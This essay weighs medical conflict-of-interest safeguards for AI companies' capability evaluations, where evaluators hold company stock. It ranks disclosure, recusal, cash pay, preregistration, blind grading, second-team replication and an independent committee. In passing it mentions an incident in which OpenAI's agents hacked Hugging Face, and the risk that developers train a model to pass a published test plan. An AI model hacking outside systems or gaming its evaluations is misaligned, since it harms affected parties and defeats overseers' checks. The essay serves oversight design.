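Medicine adopted most of its safeguards without first measuring how much bias they would prevent. The National Academies committee called its policies preventive, meaning they limit a risky interest without waiting for proof that it has distorted a particular study. An AI company could reason the same way, but each safeguard depends on something that hospitals, journals or regulators provide and that an AI company may lack.

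### Telling readers about the stock

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. An author declares her shares so that readers can treat her results with more caution. This works if readers notice the declaration and adjust their trust in the results by about the right amount, and if declaring the shares doesn't change how she behaves.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, ran a randomised trial to test how these disclosures affect readers' confidence in a study's conclusions. They used the abstracts of 75 real drug trials, all funded by companies and favourable to the drug, 58 of which had company employees among their authors. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract and rated their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10. Average confidence was 3.6 when the abstract mentioned neither the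 funder nor the authors' interests, 3.8 when it named only the funder, and 3.2 when it gave both.

Chance could easily explain these differences. But the trial was too small to detect anything but a big effect, and its results are consistent with full disclosure lowering confidence by as much as 1.3 points. The doctors were also unusually familiar with research and distrusted the abstracts from the start, so their confidence had little room to fall. Most earlier studies found that disclosure made readers more doubtful. In one that Buffel du Vaure and colleagues cite, doctors trusted industry-funded trials less whether the trials were good or bad, which penalises careful researchers as much as careless ones.

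Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make an adviser's advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guesses were too high. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, a trade newsletter's report, advisers without a conflict suggested figures within about a dollar of their private estimates. Advisers with a conflict went about $3 above their estimates, and about $7 above when the guessers knew of the conflict.

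Disclosure added about $4 of exaggeration, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that they also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. An evaluator who believes her lenient finding gives readers no such clue. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, since those known for bad advice lose business. But the public can't choose another evaluator for an unreleased model.

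If an AI company required evaluators to disclose their stock, nearly every report would carry the same declaration, because nearly every employee owns some. Readers would learn little from it unless it gave the size of each holding, how much had yet to vest and when the evaluator planned to sell. Disclosure may do more good by discouraging people from acquiring a financial interest. Cain noted in his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that people who must disclose conflicts may avoid having them. An evaluator can avoid owning stock only if her employer lets her refuse it without losing pay.

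### Keeping stockholders out of the study

In 2001 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) asked medical schools to presume that researchers with a financial stake in the outcome of a study on people may not run it. A researcher could overcome the presumption by showing compelling reasons to take part. By 2003 only 61 per cent of schools had adopted the presumption, and most of those had not defined what counts as a compelling reason.

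The National Academies committee recommended a similar rule in 2009 and said that institutions should make any exceptions public. The rule covers everyone with substantial responsibility for designing, conducting or reporting a study. It counts stock in the maker of the treatment being tested and stock in the maker of a competing treatment. The AAMC suggested treating an interest of $10,000 or more as significant.

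A researcher can qualify for an exception only if she is essential to the study. The committee's example is the inventor of an implant that requires an operation no other surgeon has mastered. Even then, the committee would prefer her to sell her stock. If she keeps it, her institution may bar her from leading the study, recruiting patients, assessing endpoints, analysing data and writing up the results. She may still help to design the study and comment on the manuscript.

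The committee gave no estimate of how much bias the rule prevents. The rule also depends on somebody else being able to do the work. A hospital can usually find another cardiologist, but a $10,000 limit would exclude almost everyone at Anthropic, where an evaluator may well hold 1,000 times as much. The company would have to call most of its evaluators essential and exempt them from the rule. Hiring from a rival wouldn't necessarily help, because the new employee might still own the rival's stock, as Jacob Coxon did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

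Dividing the work is more practical than excluding stockholders, though the division can't be quite the same as in medicine. When a stockholder helps to design a drug trial, others can criticise the written protocol before the trial starts. A stockholder who prepares an AI test, however, may also do the elicitation, and nobody can tell from the score how hard she tried. She could build the tests and explain how the model works, but someone without stock should repeat the elicitation, score the answers and write the finding.

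### Can evaluators sell?

Anthropic's evaluators can now sell their shares because the company is listed on the stock market, but only slowly. Like most newly listed companies, Anthropic has a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a time so that they don't flood the market. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports, though, that staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day.

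If the 10 per cent cap on those sales applied equally to everyone, an evaluator with $10 million of stock could have sold $1 million on the first day. She could sell another $3.5 million after the company reports its 2026 earnings, and the remaining $5.5 million in batches over the following year. She can't sell unvested stock.

A company could exempt its evaluators from the lock-ups without much effect on the market. If 50 evaluators each sold $10 million of stock at $88.30, the closing price on 20 November, they would sell about 5.7 million shares. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, and the lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion. The banks that run an offering can usually waive a lock-up, so the obstacle is mainly policy.

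Insider-trading law is harder to deal with. It forbids people to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, and an evaluator may know that an unreleased model has crossed a capability threshold. Listed companies usually let staff trade for a few weeks after each earnings report, but someone who constantly tests new models may have inside information during each of those periods.

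One solution is a 10b5-1 plan, named after the US rule that allows it. An employee without inside information fixes the timing, amount and price of her future sales, and the sales then go ahead whatever she learns later. In July 2026 Anthropic was considering such plans for all employees, according to Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Usually only top executives and some finance and legal staff have them. 董's Chinese-language report, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, cites a law firm's finding that only 13 per cent of the 100 large companies it examined required or encouraged even directors and executives to trade solely through these plans. The report also says that Anthropic wanted to keep sharing information freely among its staff.

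A plan that sets sale dates in advance would stop an evaluator from timing a sale around a finding, but she could still profit from the finding. If she is scheduled to sell shares on 1 March and judges a model in February, she gains from any finding that raises the price before the sale. She may also struggle to find a time when she knows little enough to set up a plan. It would be simpler to require her to sell her shares before she joins the evaluation team and sees any results.

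### Paying evaluators in cash

In 2024, Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay the people who evaluate risk in cash instead of equity. The evidence from medicine that cash is safer is mixed, since the two main studies from 2017 had conflicting results on personal fees. A fixed salary at least doesn't fall when a model fails a test, though the employer can still stop paying it.

The main objection in the discussion under Scholl's post was that equity makes a warning more believable. If an evaluator stands to lose money by warning of a problem, her colleagues can see that she means it. They may also listen more readily to someone who shares their interests than to a separately paid inspector who seems to belong to a rival group.

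The reply was that an evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as she can, and the company should respond in a way it has settled beforehand. If the response depends on how loyal she seems or how much she lost by giving the warning, the system is already broken. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed but didn't expect companies to work so well, and still concluded that they should pay evaluators in cash.

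The objection is right that equity can make warnings more credible, but it also makes reassurances less credible. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and equity makes them more reluctant to warn. The numbers of warnings in this table are invented.

| | Evaluators paid in cash | Evaluators paid in equity |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 dangerous models | 18 | 12 |
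| Warnings about the 80 safe models | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that a warning is correct | 69% | 86% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous despite no warning | 3% | 9% |

A company that releases a model usually relies on a finding that the model is below a threshold, not on a warning. In this example, equity triples the chance that such a finding is wrong. Equity can make a warning more credible, but not when it rewards the evaluator for announcing an impressive ability, as it may for hacking.

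Another commenter doubted that companies could afford the change. Mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs earned roughly $800,000 to $900,000 a year at the time, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing $600,000 of equity with cash for each of 1,000 employees would cost $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of employees evaluate risk, and for a team of 50 the cost would be $30 million a year, which Anthropic earned about every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

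The same change would cost about $3.2 billion a year for all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Recent grants may be larger than $600,000. Staff built up their present holdings over several years, so the total doesn't show how much the company grants in a single year. Even if each evaluator's equity were worth $6 million a year, replacing it for 50 people would cost $300 million a year, less than two days' revenue. Buying out their existing holdings, at $10 million each, would add a one-time cost of $500 million.

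Persuading evaluators to accept cash instead of stock may be harder than funding the payments. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $965 billion in three years, and anyone who took cash instead would have missed that gain. The company might have to offer evaluators more than the stock's current price. Persuading them should be easier now that the company has listed, because such growth can't continue for long from a valuation above $1 trillion.

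Moving between teams would also become more complicated, and the company would have to decide who counts as an evaluator. If it counted only the people who run tests, the chief executive would still make the final decision while holding a far larger stake than any of them. One commenter proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. That would give executives a better incentive, but somebody would have to judge whether the condition had been met, possibly decades later.

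### Fixing the tests and the rule in advance

Medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them if they wanted to publish the results, and in 2007 Congress required registration for more kinds of trials. Anyone can then check whether the published endpoint matches the original entry and whether a registered trial was never published. Registration seems to help, since Oostrom found that sponsors' drugs had a smaller advantage after 2005. But it exposes changes without preventing them, and Ramagopalan and colleagues found that 95 per cent of register entries had changed.

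An AI company could easily register the routine parts of an evaluation. Before seeing any results, evaluators would write down the tests, the tools, the number of attempts and how they would combine the scores. Registration would have settled whether to use the average or the best of Claude Mythos Preview's attempts at designing RNA, and which scaffold's results to count when Claude Opus 4.6 tried to speed up code.

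Publishing the plan for a model's biological weapons test in advance could help an attacker, or let developers train the model to pass. The company could instead deposit the plan with an outside body, or publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changes if anyone alters even one letter. When the company releases the results, a reader who has the plan can check that it matches the hash.

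Anthropic already does something similar when it sets levels for its automated research tasks before testing a model. But Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, so the company had to choose other evidence afterward. A registered decision rule would have specified beforehand what to do in that case, such as treating the model as over the threshold until an outside reviewer disagreed.

The final judgment is harder to preregister because Anthropic can't yet say which evaluations will be decisive. It can still preregister what happens if the results are unclear, which is when a financial stake can most influence the finding.

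### Scoring without knowing the model

There is good evidence that blinding reduces bias in clinical trials. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients in 21 trials. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 per cent on average. Most of the outcomes required some judgment, as many AI findings do.

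When software marks an answer right or wrong, the evaluator's hopes don't affect the mark. Blinding is more useful when experts grade long answers, such as a plan for growing a virus. The company could remove the model's name and mix its answers with those of older models, rival models and people. Graders might still recognise a model's style, so the company should also ask them to guess the source of each answer. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding has worked.

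The people who do the elicitation can't be blinded, because they have to work with the model for days. Employees who judge from experience whether the model could replace a colleague can't be blinded either. But a company could at least hide from them what depends on their answers. The title of Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 named the safety level at stake, and that title would be easy to change.

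### Having a second team repeat the test

Some journals want an outsider to repeat a company's analysis, and the FDA has suggested that statisticians independent of the sponsor prepare the reports for data monitoring committees. Repeating the whole trial would be much slower than repeating the analysis, because researchers would have to recruit new patients and wait to see whether they recover or die.

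Repeating an AI evaluation is far easier than repeating a clinical trial. A second team can test exactly the same model, often within days, using its own prompts and tools. If each team has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they share the same tools, or own the same stock, their mistakes will tend to coincide and the benefit will shrink.

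The company should normally use the higher of the two results, because if either team gets the model to show an ability, the model has it. It could also pay the second team a bonus for finding anything the first had missed. One commenter on Scholl's post suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then awarding a huge prize. Another pointed out that only people with savings could take such a job. Paying a bonus on top of a cash salary avoids that problem. Bonuses also work better for finding abilities than for predicting disasters, since a team can demonstrate an ability immediately.

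METR has repeated part of Anthropic's analysis of how much AI speeds up research, but it did so after the decision, and it checked the reasoning rather than running a new test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical limits of METR and Redwood Research's visit to OpenAI after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. Investigators spent six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A second team needs access to the model and enough time to test it before the release date.

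### A committee that owns no stock

A data monitoring committee keeps people with a stake in a trial from influencing how the evidence is first presented. The committee needs independence, expertise and a sponsor that will listen to its advice.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has some features of such a body. Its trustees have no stake in the company and, according to Anthropic, are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They can elect and remove a majority of the board, but they normally hear about a release decision only afterwards. The directors they choose may also own stock, since the prospectus lists directors other than the founders among the holders of locked-up shares.

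Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to a body like the trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. This would help, but by the time an evaluator raised a concern there, somebody inside the company would already have decided how to handle the results. Anthropic could instead send raw results to the trustees and the chief executive at the same time, and wait for the trustees' comments before any release. The trustees would need a few technical staff of their own, paid in cash, so that they didn't depend on the evaluators to interpret the results. They would also need the power to delay a release, which OpenAI's committee already has.

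### Which safeguards transfer best?

This ranking is a judgment of how well each safeguard would work if an AI company adopted it now. No experiment has compared the safeguards inside an AI company.

| Rank | Safeguard | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repetition by a second team | Easier than in medicine, and it can catch weak elicitation |
| 2 | Committee without equity | Suitable bodies exist, but Anthropic's sees results too late |
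| 3 | Cash pay for evaluators | Affordable, but colleagues and executives keep their stock |
| 4 | Advance registration | Works for tests and scores, less well for the final judgment |
| 5 | Blind scoring | Works for graded answers, but not for elicitation |
| 6 | Recusal and divestment | Few qualified insiders have no stake, and selling is slow |
| 7 | Disclosure | Readers already assume that staff own stock |

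Cash pay ranks third because it removes a motive but doesn't correct mistakes. A second team can catch an error whether it came from stock, friendship or haste. But the company should pay that team in cash too, because a reviewer with $10 million of stock has much the same reason as the first evaluator to accept a reassuring result.

Divestment would rank higher if a company bought out its evaluators' stock when they joined the team, since the lock-up and insider-trading rules would then hardly matter. Registration would rank higher if companies found tests that could settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Disclosure would become more useful if only some evaluators owned stock, because readers could then compare the two groups' findings.
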